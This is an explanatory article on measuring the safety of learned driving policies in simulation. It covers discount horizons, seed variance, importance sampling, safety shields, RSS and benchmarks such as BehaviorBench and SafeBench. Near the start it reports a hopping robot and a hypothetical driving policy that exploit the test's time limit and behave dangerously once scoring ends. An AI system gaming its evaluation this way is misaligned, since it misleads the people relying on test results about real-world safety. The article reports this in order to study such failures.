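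A policy trained in short episodes can still work over long periods. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps, using the correction for time limits. It learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that the same correction significantly improved results on walking and running tasks.

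For tasks that do end at a fixed time, Pardo and colleagues recommend giving the policy the remaining time as an input, but the resulting policy may be useless outside the test. Their hopping robot, rewarded for distance, learned to throw itself forward and fall just as time ran out. A driving policy given the remaining time could likewise learn to get into a dangerous position in the last few seconds, because any crash would come after the test had ended.

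### Five seconds of foresight

Even in a long episode, the discount factor *γ* limits how far ahead the policy looks. A reward *t* decisions away has weight *γ*ᵗ, and these weights add up to

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

This sum is called the effective horizon. Rewards beyond it still count, but those much further away count for little. The Farama Foundation's introductory example for the fast motorway task sets *γ* to 0.8, which gives an effective horizon of 5 decisions, or 5 seconds. With that setting, a crash 10 seconds away has 11% of the weight of an immediate one. An older parking example, in highway-env's *Getting Started*, uses 0.95, which gives 20 decisions. Yan and colleagues use 0.99, which gives 100 decisions, but their policy decides eight times a second, so its effective horizon is only 12.5 seconds.

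With highway-v0's rewards and a discount factor of 0.8, a policy that maximised discounted reward would choose ten seconds of fast driving followed by a certain crash over driving slowly and safely forever. A car in the right-hand lane earns 0.73 a second at 20 metres per second and 1 a second at 30. Driving slowly and safely forever has a discounted value of 0.73/(1 − 0.8), or about 3.7, while driving fast for ten seconds and then crashing has a value of about 4.5. Driving fast has the higher value whenever the crash is at least six seconds away.

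In practice, the policy can often change its action in time. A crash carries more weight as it gets closer, and the policy then brakes or changes lane if it still can. The short horizon is a problem when the car has to act early, for example when it is approaching stationary traffic too fast to stop if it brakes late. Longer test episodes would reveal this weakness but not fix it, because the policy would still have been trained to account for only the next few seconds.

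### Testing one policy or testing a method

Reinforcement learning uses random numbers in training to set the network's initial values and to vary the actions the car tries and the traffic it meets. A *seed* is the number that starts the random sequence. Two training runs with the same code but different seeds can produce policies that drive differently.

Pardo and colleagues saw this in a small task called Queue of Cars. A car stuck in a slow queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% risk of hitting oncoming traffic. A standard algorithm that could not observe the remaining time learned different poor strategies depending on the random seed. Tetteh and Fleming's repeated training runs, described in the previous section, showed a similar instability in MetaDrive.

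Running more test episodes of one policy doesn't measure this variation, because all of them use the same trained network. If researchers train *m* policies and test each for *n* episodes, the variance of the average collision rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{m} + \frac{v}{mn}$$

where *σ*²<sub>seed</sub> is the variance in the true collision rate from one policy to another, and *v* is the average variance from one episode to the next. Increasing *n* shrinks only the second term. Suppose that four in five training runs produce a policy that never crashes and the fifth produces one that crashes in 10% of episodes. A team that trains once and tests for 10,000 episodes will probably see no collisions and calculate a limit of 0.03%. That limit is correct for its policy, but the method's average rate is 2%.

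The reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule also applies to training runs, but there are so few of them that the exact formula is needed. If a team trains five policies and all are safe, the 95% upper limit on the share of training runs that produce an unsafe policy is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. The limit is 63% for three policies and 26% for ten. The Farama Foundation's motorway example shows training curves for five seeds, which is enough to reveal large differences between runs but not to rule out an occasional bad policy.

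A company that intends to deploy one particular policy can reasonably care less about how others perform, provided it doesn't choose that policy by its test score and then quote the same score as evidence. If ten policies all crash in 1% of episodes and a team tests each one 100 times, there is a 99% chance that at least one will have no collisions. The team would need to test its chosen policy again on new episodes.

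### Making rare dangers common

Most simulated driving is uneventful, so an ordinary test spends nearly all its time on situations that provide no information about crashes. Rare-event testing makes dangerous situations more frequent, then adjusts the results to account for their increased frequency.

Suppose a sudden cut-in happens in one out of 10,000 ordinary episodes. A tester changes the traffic so that it happens in one out of ten, runs 10,000 episodes and records 200 crashes, all after cut-ins. Because cut-ins were 1,000 times as common as in ordinary traffic, each crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimated rate in ordinary traffic is 0.2 crashes per 10,000 episodes, or one in 50,000. A test of 10,000 ordinary episodes would most likely have recorded no crashes.

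The general method is called importance sampling. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of an episode *x* in ordinary traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the altered traffic, the estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{crash in } x_i]\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Choosing *q* is difficult because a motorway episode contains many cars, each making a decision every tenth of a second, and most ways of making them more aggressive produce very uneven weights. Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), used reinforcement learning to train the background traffic instead of the car under test. The background cars nearly always drive as a model of human traffic predicts. At selected moments, the car posing the greatest threat makes a hostile move, with a probability that a neural network has learned. To train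 this network, the researchers discarded the moments when nothing dangerous could happen, which in one demonstration removed 99.3% of the steps.

On a two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million tests of 400 metres each in ordinary simulated traffic, but only about 91,000 in the trained traffic, roughly 2,100 times fewer. The trained traffic caused a crash in about one test in 300, compared with one in 6 million for ordinary traffic. After reweighting, the two crash-rate estimates agreed. Across all their experiments, Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of a thousand to a hundred thousand times. The largest came from a real car surrounded by virtual traffic on two test tracks, where 156 and 117 tests were enough.

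In their simulations of a three-lane motorway, ordinary simulation needed about 38 to 50 million kilometres in total, whether each test covered 400 metres or 25 km, so the crash rate per kilometre must have been much the same in short and long tests. Dangers that build up slowly apparently added little to the crash rate for that car in that traffic, though a learned policy in highway-v0 might behave differently.

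Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the result of testing in the ordinary simulated traffic. How well they match real crash rates depends on *P*, the model of that traffic. In the cut-in example, if real drivers cut in ten times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate is ten times the estimate, and running more simulated tests will not reveal the error. Models also have the least data on rare, dangerous behaviour.

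For their simulations, the researchers replaced SUMO's crash-free default drivers, which they considered unsuitable for safety tests, with models fitted to large recordings of human driving in Michigan. For the track tests, however, they used simplified traffic based on randomised versions of IDM and MOBIL to keep the number of tests manageable. The hundred-thousand-fold speed-up was therefore obtained with the less realistic traffic.

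Importance sampling also requires *q* to be above zero for every crash that could happen in ordinary traffic. If the tester never tries some dangerous move, the estimate comes out too low. Feng and colleagues saw this underestimate when they trained the hostile traffic only on situations that it had produced. If the traffic model leaves out a move, reweighting cannot restore it. The background cars in their simulations could not brake harder than 4 m/s², so a car under test never had to react to an emergency stop.

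## Proofs of safety and the assumptions behind them

A proof can cover every possible situation if its assumptions hold, while a test covers only the situations that come up in it. A neural network trained by trial and error is very hard to analyse directly, so researchers usually prove the safety of the shield that checks its actions.

### A shield for changing lanes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, by Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, describes a shield built by Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich. On a simulated motorway, the policy chooses whether to move left, move right or stay in its lane.

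The shield first predicts everywhere the other cars could go, given their physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on reversing on a motorway. Suppose the car ahead is travelling at 25 m/s and can brake at up to 11.5 m/s². In the next 2.7 seconds, it would cover 67.5 metres at a steady speed but only 27 metres under maximum braking. The predicted area must include both positions, everything between them, and anywhere the car could reach by accelerating or changing lanes.

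The shield then plans a path of up to 2.7 seconds for each action and rejects any path that overlaps a predicted area at any moment. It also checks that the car would still be safe if it braked fully at the end of each path. The car never carries out this braking. The check rules out paths that avoid a collision for 2.7 seconds but leave the car too close to stop in time.

The policy chooses from the actions that remain. If none remain, a separately verified cruise controller takes over and keeps the car at a safe distance in its lane, so the car has a safe fallback after every permitted action.

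Krasowski and colleagues trained and tested policies on drone recordings of German motorways, using log replay in scenarios of about 12.5 seconds. Without the shield, policies using two types of network caused collisions in 0.8% and 1.3% of test scenarios and reached their goal in 97.1% and 95.0%. With the shield, neither type caused a collision, but they reached the goal less often, in 75.4% and 87.5% of scenarios.

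When the researchers removed the shield from the policies trained with it, those policies collided in 27% and 23% of scenarios. The shield had kept them out of dangerous situations during training, so they had not learned to handle them. Policies trained without the shield caused no collisions once it was added, and they reached the goal in 87% of scenarios. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the shield, and the policy may drive badly without it.

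### Control barrier functions and RSS

A *control barrier function*, written *h*(*x*), measures how much safety margin the car has in state *x*, for example how far the gap ahead exceeds the safe distance. The car is safe while *h* is zero or more, and it stays safe if every action satisfies

$$\dot h(x) \ge -\gamma\, h(x)$$

The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly when it is large but only slowly as it approaches zero. With *γ* = 3 per second, a car with 10 metres to spare may lose margin at up to 30 metres per second. With 1 metre to spare the limit is 3 metres per second, and with nothing to spare the margin must not shrink. The safety layer makes the smallest change to the policy's steering and acceleration that satisfies the condition.

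*Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) applied such a layer to motorway driving. The layer reduced the collision rate to zero, from 3.07% of test scenarios in recorded traffic and 0.89% in SUMO. However, the share of SUMO scenarios in which the car reached its goal fell from 88% to 69%. It rose to 82% when Wang penalised the policy for needing corrections.

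The method depends on how well the layer predicts other cars. Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, found that the method became less safe the further ahead the car planned. It assumed that the cars in front would stay in their lanes and brake as hard as possible, so it did not account for lane changes.

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a set of rules that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. One rule sets the minimum gap between a car and the one ahead:

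$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \right]_+$$

Here *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during its response time *ρ*, and must then brake at *b*<sub>min</sub> or harder. The front car may brake at up to *b*<sub>max</sub>. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. Like the Krauss model's condition, the formula compares the two cars' stopping distances.

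If the gap falls below *d*<sub>min</sub>, the rear car must brake until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule will never hit the car ahead, provided that the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *b*<sub>max</sub>. A higher *b*<sub>max</sub> covers more real drivers but requires longer gaps. Without a limit on the front car's braking, the rear car would have to treat every car ahead as stationary.

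### Collisions that someone else causes

No shield can prevent every collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by traffic on a motorway, which may have no escape if another car swerves into it. They aim instead for a car that never *causes* an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. The Munich group uses a similar standard, legal safety.

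The choice of standard can change a result considerably. Wang and Althoff tested a newer Munich shield on 2,816 scenarios from recorded motorway traffic, choosing the ego vehicle's intended actions at random. The ego vehicle caused no collisions, but 11.5% of the scenarios ended in collisions that the researchers attributed to other vehicles. In another 16.5%, the shield could not find a safe initial plan along the road, and they removed these scenarios before training.

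Krasowski and colleagues excluded scenarios with collisions that the ego vehicle did not cause, reasoning that some of these collisions may have happened only because recorded cars cannot react to it. The exclusion is reasonable for testing whether the shield works as designed, but the resulting 0% does not show how often other vehicles would hit the ego vehicle.

In *Enhancing Safety for Autonomous Agents in Partly Concealed Urban Traffic Environments*, Haritz, Wanke and Liebig (2024) likewise attribute all the collisions their shielded cars still had to simulated vehicles. Readers need the total number of collisions and the rule for assigning fault to judge such claims.

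### Five premises

The guarantee is a conditional argument: if five premises hold, the ego vehicle will not cause a collision.

| Premise | In a simulator | On a road |
|---|---|---|
| The car perceives other road users correctly | Usually true, because the simulator supplies exact positions | Sensors make errors, and some road users are hidden |
| The car moves as the shield's model predicts | True if the shield and simulator use compatible models | Tyres, brakes, slopes and ice change the response |
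| Others stay within the stated limits | Depends on how the researchers program or select the traffic | Some drivers break the rules |
| The car starts in a safe state | Researchers can choose the start or discard unsafe ones | Another driver can create an unsafe state at any time |
| The software carries out the proved method in time | Testing can find errors, but the simulation can wait for slow code | Traffic does not wait |

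Perception is a problem on the road even with good sensors. Wang and Althoff allow for errors of 0.1 metres in the ego vehicle's initial position and 0.1 metres per second in its speed, but Koopman, Osyk and Weast (*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, 2019) point out that a run of unusually bad measurements could exceed any such allowance. Safety proofs also need an assumption about hidden road users. Koschi and Althoff (*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, 2020) extend the Munich group's predictions to road users who might be out of sight. Haritz and colleagues assume a stationary car at the edge of the hidden area, which would not cover a car that is already moving.

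The required gap also depends heavily on the vehicles and the road. Koopman and colleagues calculated RSS distances for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time of half a second. If the rear car can brake at 0.6 times the acceleration of gravity and the front car at no more than 0.7 times, the gap is 27 metres. Across the braking abilities they considered, the gap ranged from 1.4 to 727 metres. The longest gap is for a rear car on ice following a car whose braking has no assumed limit. A car that always allowed for this case would be safe but almost useless in ordinary traffic.

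The researchers suggest dividing driving conditions into narrow categories, such as flat dry roads or icy hills, and proving safety separately for each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right category. Wang and Althoff recommend comparing the shield's model of vehicle motion with recordings from the real vehicle.

The limits on other drivers involve a similar trade-off. Krasowski and colleagues explain that if the limits are too wide, the predicted areas fill the road and leave the car little room. If they are too narrow, a real driver can leave the predicted area and the guarantee fails.

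Software based on a correct proof can still be wrong if it omits one of the proof's conditions. The RSS proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car can, but the statement of the distance formula omits this condition. Koopman and colleagues found that without it, the formula can give a gap at which the cars collide while both are still braking, and they added a correction for this case. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) applies formal verification and testing to RSS.

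The guarantee also depends on computing speed. Wang and Althoff's safety layer took 473 milliseconds on average, although the car was supposed to make a new plan every 400. A simulator can pause until the calculation is finished. The researchers expect faster code to reduce the delay, but the guarantee would not be reliable on a road without that code.

### Predictions at a SUMO junction

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019) accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for a simpler method. In their SUMO simulation, a car has to turn at a junction without traffic lights. The policy can wait or set off at one of three accelerations.

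The shield predicts that each approaching car will keep its current speed, then surrounds the predicted position with a margin that grows over time. The researchers fitted this margin to measured prediction errors. The shield blocks any acceleration that would make the ego vehicle's planned path overlap one of these areas. The policy learns to choose among the remaining accelerations, for example to keep as far as possible from other cars.

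The researchers recorded no collisions in 20,000 simulated training trials for each network. The smallest distance they observed was 4 metres, so the result does not depend only on SUMO's collision counter. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit on the collision rate of 0.015% per trial for this traffic.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker. It assumes that other drivers follow a known statistical pattern and do not try to cause a crash. Under these assumptions, the probability of a given car going outside a margin of *κ* standard deviations is at most 1/(2*κ*²). The paper's worked example uses a margin of 7.6 standard deviations, so the limit is about 0.9% for each car and above 4% for five nearby cars combined.

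The trials were also designed to satisfy some of the premises. The other cars used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), and the 20-second clock started only once the shield had found a safe action. Isele and colleagues checked a trained policy on a real car at a T-junction in California, but they give no collision figures for it.

### Cut-ins that broke the protection

*Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) compares an RSS braking rule with a learned safeguard in deliberately aggressive traffic. The simulated drivers change lanes aggressively and use IDM with desired time gaps of only 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 in highway-v0. The learned safeguard simulates possible futures and intervenes when another action looks clearly safer than the driving policy's choice.

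Each safeguard supervised the same driving policy in 15,000 runs of up to 30 seconds. The car had 61 collisions with RSS (8.5 per 1,000 km) and 54 with the learned safeguard (7.5 per 1,000 km). A difference of seven collisions could easily be due to chance, but the car also braked hard far less often with the learned safeguard, 420 times compared with 666.

Cao and colleagues explain that a car in the next lane could cut in suddenly and then brake hard. Suppose the ego vehicle and the other car are both travelling at 27 m/s, and the other car moves in 10 metres ahead and immediately brakes to a stop at 4 m/s², the limit in this simulation. With the study's settings, RSS requires a gap of about 28 metres, so the situation is already unsafe. If the ego vehicle starts braking equally hard 0.75 seconds later, the other car is by then 3 m/s slower. The difference remains as both cars brake, and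 they collide about 3.7 seconds after the other car began braking.

The cut-in breaks the premise that the starting state is safe, so the crash does not disprove RSS. RSS also has a rule against reckless cut-ins, under which the other driver would be responsible. Cao and colleagues tested only the following-distance rule and counted every collision, whoever caused it. The result also depends on the ego vehicle's weak brakes. If the ego vehicle could brake at 8 m/s², it would lose only about 2 metres of the gap and avoid the crash. The RSS formula printed in the paper is also missing a square, and if the simulation code had the same error, the test was not fair.

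A safeguard based on reachable positions, which could steer as well as brake, did no better than RSS. It had 66 collisions in 7,194 km, or 9.2 per 1,000 km, although the paper's table gives 8.2. When the researchers used importance sampling to reweight the results to match a model of ordinary traffic, the estimates fell to 8.0 collisions per million km for RSS and 4.8 for the learned safeguard.

### What carries over to the road

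The advantage of a proof over a measured collision rate is that its conclusion holds wherever its premises do. If a shield is correct for every car that never brakes harder than a stated limit, it is correct for such a car both in SUMO and on a motorway. A measured rate applies only to the mixture of situations in the test.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a simulator validated for one policy may be wrong for another. A new policy might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator might not reproduce their confusion. A shield's proof does not depend on the policy it constrains, so developers can retrain the policy without redoing the proof. They still have to check that other drivers' responses to the new policy stay within the limits the proof assumes.

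A simulator built to satisfy a proof's assumptions cannot test them. If the simulated drivers always stay within the limits the shield assumes, and the shield receives their exact positions, a collision-free result mainly shows that the code is correct. This is worth checking, but the result would be the same even if real drivers broke those limits every day. Recorded traffic is a better test of the limits because real people drove the cars.

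Researchers can also break a premise on purpose, as Yan and colleagues did with the forced lane changes in their merging study. Such a test shows how badly the protection fails when a premise is false, but not how often that happens on real roads.

Other recent work relaxes the requirement for certainty. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model to calculate the risk of each action and blocks any action whose risk is above a chosen threshold, such as 1% or 0.1%. It can also assume an opponent that makes the worst possible move. The demonstrations use small grid worlds, where a complete model is much easier to build than for traffic. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) also aims to guarantee a probability of safety.

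*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts RSS to cars that run some of their driving functions on remote computers. Any network delay then has to fit within the response time *ρ*. In the 27-metre example above, each extra tenth of a second would lengthen the required gap by about 4 metres.

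## Experiments that change the scenarios and the other drivers

A measured collision rate depends on assumptions about other drivers that would be explicit in a safety proof. The rate alone doesn't show how much those assumptions matter, but researchers can test this by keeping a policy fixed and changing the scenarios or the background traffic. In one such experiment, a policy caused a collision in 0.5% of difficult scenarios when copies of itself drove the other cars. The figure rose to 4% among IDM cars and to 21% in log replay.

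### BehaviorBench and its score

That experiment is part of BehaviorBench, a set of tests that Distelzweig and colleagues published in May 2026. It compares *planners*, which can be learned policies or programs with hand-written rules. The tests run in PufferDrive, a simulator built for speed that has no camera images, traffic lights or stop signs. It gives the planner the exact positions of the 31 nearest road users. The team trained its policies for 100 billion steps, counting every car's steps separately. Each step is a tenth of a second, so this amounts to more than 300 years of driving. The training took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors.

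The scenarios start from recordings of real traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Random1k contains 1,000 scenarios drawn at random, and Interactive1k contains the 1,000 that score highest on a measure of interaction. The score rises with the number of road users whose paths crossed the recorded driver's, the time that driver spent less than three seconds from a collision, and the number of vehicles nearby. The score halves if the route needs no turn or lane change. Because the ranking uses only what people did, it doesn't single out scenarios in which a particular planner had failed.

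Each run gets a score between 0 and 1, which the tables below multiply by 100:

$$\text{Score} = (1-F)(1-O)\,G\,\big(0.2\,S_{\text{comfort}} + 0.5\,S_{\text{lane}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{centre}}\big)$$

*F* is 1 if the ego vehicle caused a collision, *O* is 1 if it left the road, and *G* is 1 if it reached its goal. The three *S* terms reward smooth driving, pointing along the lane and staying near its centre. A car that waits safely until time runs out scores 0, the same as one that crashes. On Interactive1k among IDM traffic, for example, a plain IDM planner caused collisions in just 1.7% of runs, but it reached its goal in 15.4% and scored only 15.11.

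### Eight kinds of traffic

| Traffic | How the other cars drive |
|---|---|
| IDM | Follow the lane and adjust their speed to the car ahead |
| Self-play | Use a policy that trained by driving every car in the scene |
| SMART | Imitate recorded human driving, half a second at a time |
| Log replay | Repeat their recorded movements |
| Aggressive | Speed limit of 45 m/s, weak collision penalty, accept being one second from a collision |
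| Normal | Speed limit of 20 m/s, collision penalty ten times as large, three seconds |
| Cautious | Speed limit of 10 m/s, same penalty as normal, eight seconds |
| Mixture | Aggressive, normal and cautious cars together |

A single network produces the aggressive, normal and cautious styles. During training, its inputs included ten settings that changed from one episode to the next, such as the size of the collision penalty and the speed limit. The network learned to drive in whatever way the current settings rewarded, so a tester can choose a style by fixing the settings.

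The self-play planner had a simpler reward, with points for reaching the goal and penalties for colliding or leaving the road. The rule-based planner, PDM, compares 15 ways of following its lane at different speeds and picks the best. The hybrid uses PDM until all 15 options look unacceptable. It then simulates each of the self-play policy's eight most likely actions for one second and takes the highest-scoring one.

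### One planner, different company

These are the scores on Interactive1k. Those for the self-play planner and the hybrid are averages over three training runs.

| Traffic | PDM | SMART as planner | Self-play planner | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 29.23 | 33.84 | 59.45 | 73.98 |
| SMART | 30.44 | 36.76 | 47.23 | 62.90 |
| IDM | 24.11 | 28.13 | 45.08 | 57.10 |
| Log replay | 20.68 | 38.29 | 37.07 | 52.37 |
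| Aggressive | 20.76 | 23.68 | 46.47 | 53.21 |
| Normal | 14.02 | 18.77 | 42.57 | 46.98 |
| Mixture | 12.69 | 14.92 | 42.57 | 44.88 |
| Cautious | 8.42 | 9.96 | 40.14 | 39.10 |

The hybrid came first in every row but the last, where the gap is smaller than the variation between training runs. Part of its lead comes from choosing its fallback actions with the same formula that BehaviorBench uses to score them.

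A score can fall because of more crashes or fewer arrivals. The detailed results for the self-play planner report the two separately. These results seem to come from a single training run, since the scores printed beside them differ slightly from the averages above.

| Traffic | Caused a collision | Left the road | Reached the goal | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.5% | 0.2% | 96.9% | 2.4% |
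| IDM | 4.0% | 0.4% | 80.2% | 15.4% |
| Cautious | 5.1% | 2.3% | 69.6% | 23.0% |
| Log replay | 21.2% | 0.8% | 63.7% | 14.3% |

The last column is the remainder after subtracting the other three. It includes runs that timed out and collisions that another vehicle caused, so the total collision rate may be higher than the figure in the first column.

With 1,000 scenarios per row, chance can't explain a rise from 5 collisions to 40. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that the policy had overfitted to the drivers it trained with. When copies of one policy control every car, they can learn conventions that work only among themselves, such as who goes first at a junction, and an IDM car doesn't follow those conventions.

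The team tested the policy at intervals throughout training. It almost never caused a collision when driving among copies of itself, but in IDM traffic it caused collisions about ten times as often, with no steady improvement as training continued. A more detailed reward, with terms for comfort and lane-keeping, widened this gap.

Varied training partners might work better. Distelzweig and colleagues credit GigaFlow, an earlier self-play system that also varied its reward settings, with producing robust policies after 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. But their own network with adjustable settings, driving in its normal style, caused collisions in 3.7% of interactive scenarios with IDM traffic, hardly better than the simple policy's 4.0%.

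### Blame in log replay

Because replayed cars never brake for the ego vehicle, a planner can collide with one by crossing a junction two seconds later than the recorded driver did.

BehaviorBench tries to count only collisions that the ego vehicle caused, using rules adapted from the nuPlan benchmark. The ego vehicle is at fault if it hits a stationary vehicle or runs into one ahead of it. If it is hit from the side or from behind, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes. Under these rules, a planner is not at fault if it is driving straight when a replayed car hits it from behind. It is still at fault if it meets the replayed car head-on in the junction, or if it moves into a reasonable gap and gets hit because the recorded driver never slowed down.

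The 21.2% therefore includes both bad driving and collisions that an attentive human in the other car would have prevented, and the test can't separate them. A planner that stays close to what the recorded driver did has an advantage, because the gaps in the replayed traffic fit that driver's timing. This may be why SMART, which imitates people, reached its goal more often in log replay than in any other traffic. It also scored slightly higher there than the self-play planner, although Distelzweig and colleagues write that the self-play planner led all planners other than the hybrid in every type of traffic on this set.

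All eight conditions still use some log replay. Pedestrians and cyclists always repeat their recorded movements, and under the rules the ego vehicle is at fault for any contact with them.

### What a lane follower can pass

nuPlan combines 1,282 hours of driving recorded in four cities with a simulator for testing planners. Researchers often use a subset called Val14, which has 1,118 scenarios. PDM scores 92.13 out of 100 on it. At each step, PDM assumes that every other vehicle will keep its current velocity for four seconds. It then simulates its 15 lane-following options, discards those that would hit something and chooses among the rest by progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. It can't change lanes and doesn't consider how others might respond to it. Distelzweig and colleagues argue that a test on which such a planner does so well hardly measures interaction.

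interPlan is a harder test built from nuPlan. Its designers made 80 scenarios by hand, in eight categories, and added more assertive and more conservative versions of IDM. Distelzweig and colleagues ran their planners on both tests, after training a self-play policy on nuPlan's maps.

| Planner | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---|
| PDM | 92.13 | 41.68 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitates human driving) | 82.80 | 25.76 |
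| Self-play | 67.24 | 42.10 |
| Hybrid | 92.49 | 43.24 |

PDM's 25-point lead over the self-play planner disappeared on interPlan. Distelzweig and colleagues say the self-play planner surpassed PDM, but it led by only 0.42 points, and a single interPlan scenario can be worth up to 1.25, so the result is effectively a tie.

Safety accounts for only a small part of PDM's fall. Between Val14 and interPlan, its no-collision score dropped from 97.90 to 91.25, while its route-progress score halved, from 90.26 to 44.91. The planner that looked best on Val14 mostly got stuck on interPlan. Collision studies that use easy scenarios can therefore miss that a planner does well only because it never has to do anything difficult. A slow car in highway-v0 benefits in the same way because it meets little traffic.

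### Learned drivers in place of IDM

Experiments that change only the scenarios don't show how much the other drivers' behavior affects the results. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) keeps nuPlan's scenarios but replaces its IDM cars with a neural network that generates human-like movements. The network controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, judged by distance, relative speed and direction, and the rest repeat their recorded movements. The researchers tested eight planners on a random set of scenarios and a hard set. The table gives results for three of them and for a replay of the human driver's recorded path.

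| Planner | Random: IDM traffic | Random: learned traffic | Hard: IDM traffic | Hard: learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM | 91.64 | 90.62 | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.21 | 88.46 | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (imitates human driving) | 78.86 | 84.98 | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| Recorded human path | 75.86 | 94.25 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

PDM still scored highest on the random set, but its lead over the Diffusion Planner shrank from 8 points to 2. On the hard set, both imitation planners outscored PDM.

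The bottom row is a useful check on IDM. On the random set with IDM cars, the path that a person had driven scored 16 points lower than PDM. Peng and colleagues show examples of IDM cars cutting into the ego vehicle's path or forcing their way through at junctions, which people would usually avoid. IDM can therefore yield too little as well as too much, depending on the road layout. In the lane-keeping traffic of highway-v0 it brakes for almost anything, but at a junction it may not respond to a car coming from the side.

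Peng and colleagues conclude that their benchmark is fairer and that rule-based planners had benefited from IDM's simplicity. Two features of the experiment weaken this conclusion. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that the hard set's scenarios were chosen for how badly PDM did on them, which puts PDM at a disadvantage. The learned traffic also uses the same type of network as the Diffusion Planner to imitate human drivers, so that planner may be benefiting from traffic that behaves like it, as the self-play planner did in BehaviorBench.

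The BehaviorBench results fit the second explanation better. When SMART cars replaced IDM cars on Interactive1k, PDM's score rose from 24.11 to 30.44, which is hard to explain if PDM depends on IDM traffic. When SMART was the planner, it caused collisions in 14.3% of runs among IDM cars and 4.3% among other SMART cars. In both benchmarks, planners that imitate people did better among traffic that imitates people.

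### Scenarios built to cause crashes

In *SafeBench*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2022) made CARLA's traffic deliberately dangerous. They started from eight kinds of situation that often precede real crashes, such as a cyclist appearing from behind an obstacle or another driver running a red light, and used ten routes for each. Four algorithms searched for starting positions or movements of the other road users that would make a learned driver crash. For comparison, the researchers ran the same situations with the other vehicles on autopilot.

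They trained cars with four standard reinforcement learning algorithms in ordinary traffic. The overall score below combines ten measures, and collisions count for about half of it.

| Algorithm | Score, ordinary traffic | Score, dangerous traffic | Collision rate, dangerous traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 78.0% |
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 82.9% |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 78.3% |
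| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 60.3% |

SAC had the best score in ordinary traffic and the worst in dangerous traffic. The results are weak evidence for the trade-off that Xu and colleagues see between the two. Three of the four algorithms scored within 0.014 points of each other in ordinary traffic, there are no error bars, and the fourth, DDPG, did poorly in both kinds of traffic.

The collision rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the scenarios. They generated 3,140 scenarios, ran these same four algorithms on all of them, and kept the 2,352 in which at least two of the algorithms crashed. If the same crashes happen again on a rerun, this filter alone guarantees an average collision rate of at least 50%.

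The cars also received little information about their surroundings. Their only inputs were four numbers: the distance to the next point on the route, two measures of their own motion and a signal for a vehicle in front. These provide hardly any warning of someone crossing from the side. When the researchers added an overhead picture of the surroundings, PPO's collision rate fell to 41.6%, though SAC's only fell to 78.2%. The reward, as the researchers describe it, also did little to discourage collisions. It subtracted 1 point for a collision and 10 for exceeding a speed threshold.

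SafeBench still shows that a high score in ordinary traffic says little about emergencies, though its collision rates apply only to the chosen scenarios.

### A cost limit when the traffic changes

None of the experiments described so far used a cost limit, the main tool of safe reinforcement learning. Kamran, Simão and colleagues (2022) tested cost limits in simulated merging in *A Modern Perspective on Safe Automated Driving for Different Traffic Dynamics*. They varied how likely other drivers were to cooperate and how those who cooperated made room. A reward tuned for one kind of traffic did not necessarily give the best behaviour in another. They report that methods with a cost limit stayed safe and efficient without retuning.

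The earlier merging example suggests why. Taking a gap worth 60 extra points raised the expected reward whenever the crash probability was below about 11%. Suppose fewer drivers make room, so the next gap takes longer to arrive and taking this one is worth 120 points. With the same 500-point loss from a crash, taking the gap raises the expected reward at any crash probability below 19%. The reward now favours riskier driving, although the designer has changed nothing. A learner with a cost limit would respond to the extra crashes by raising its own penalty.

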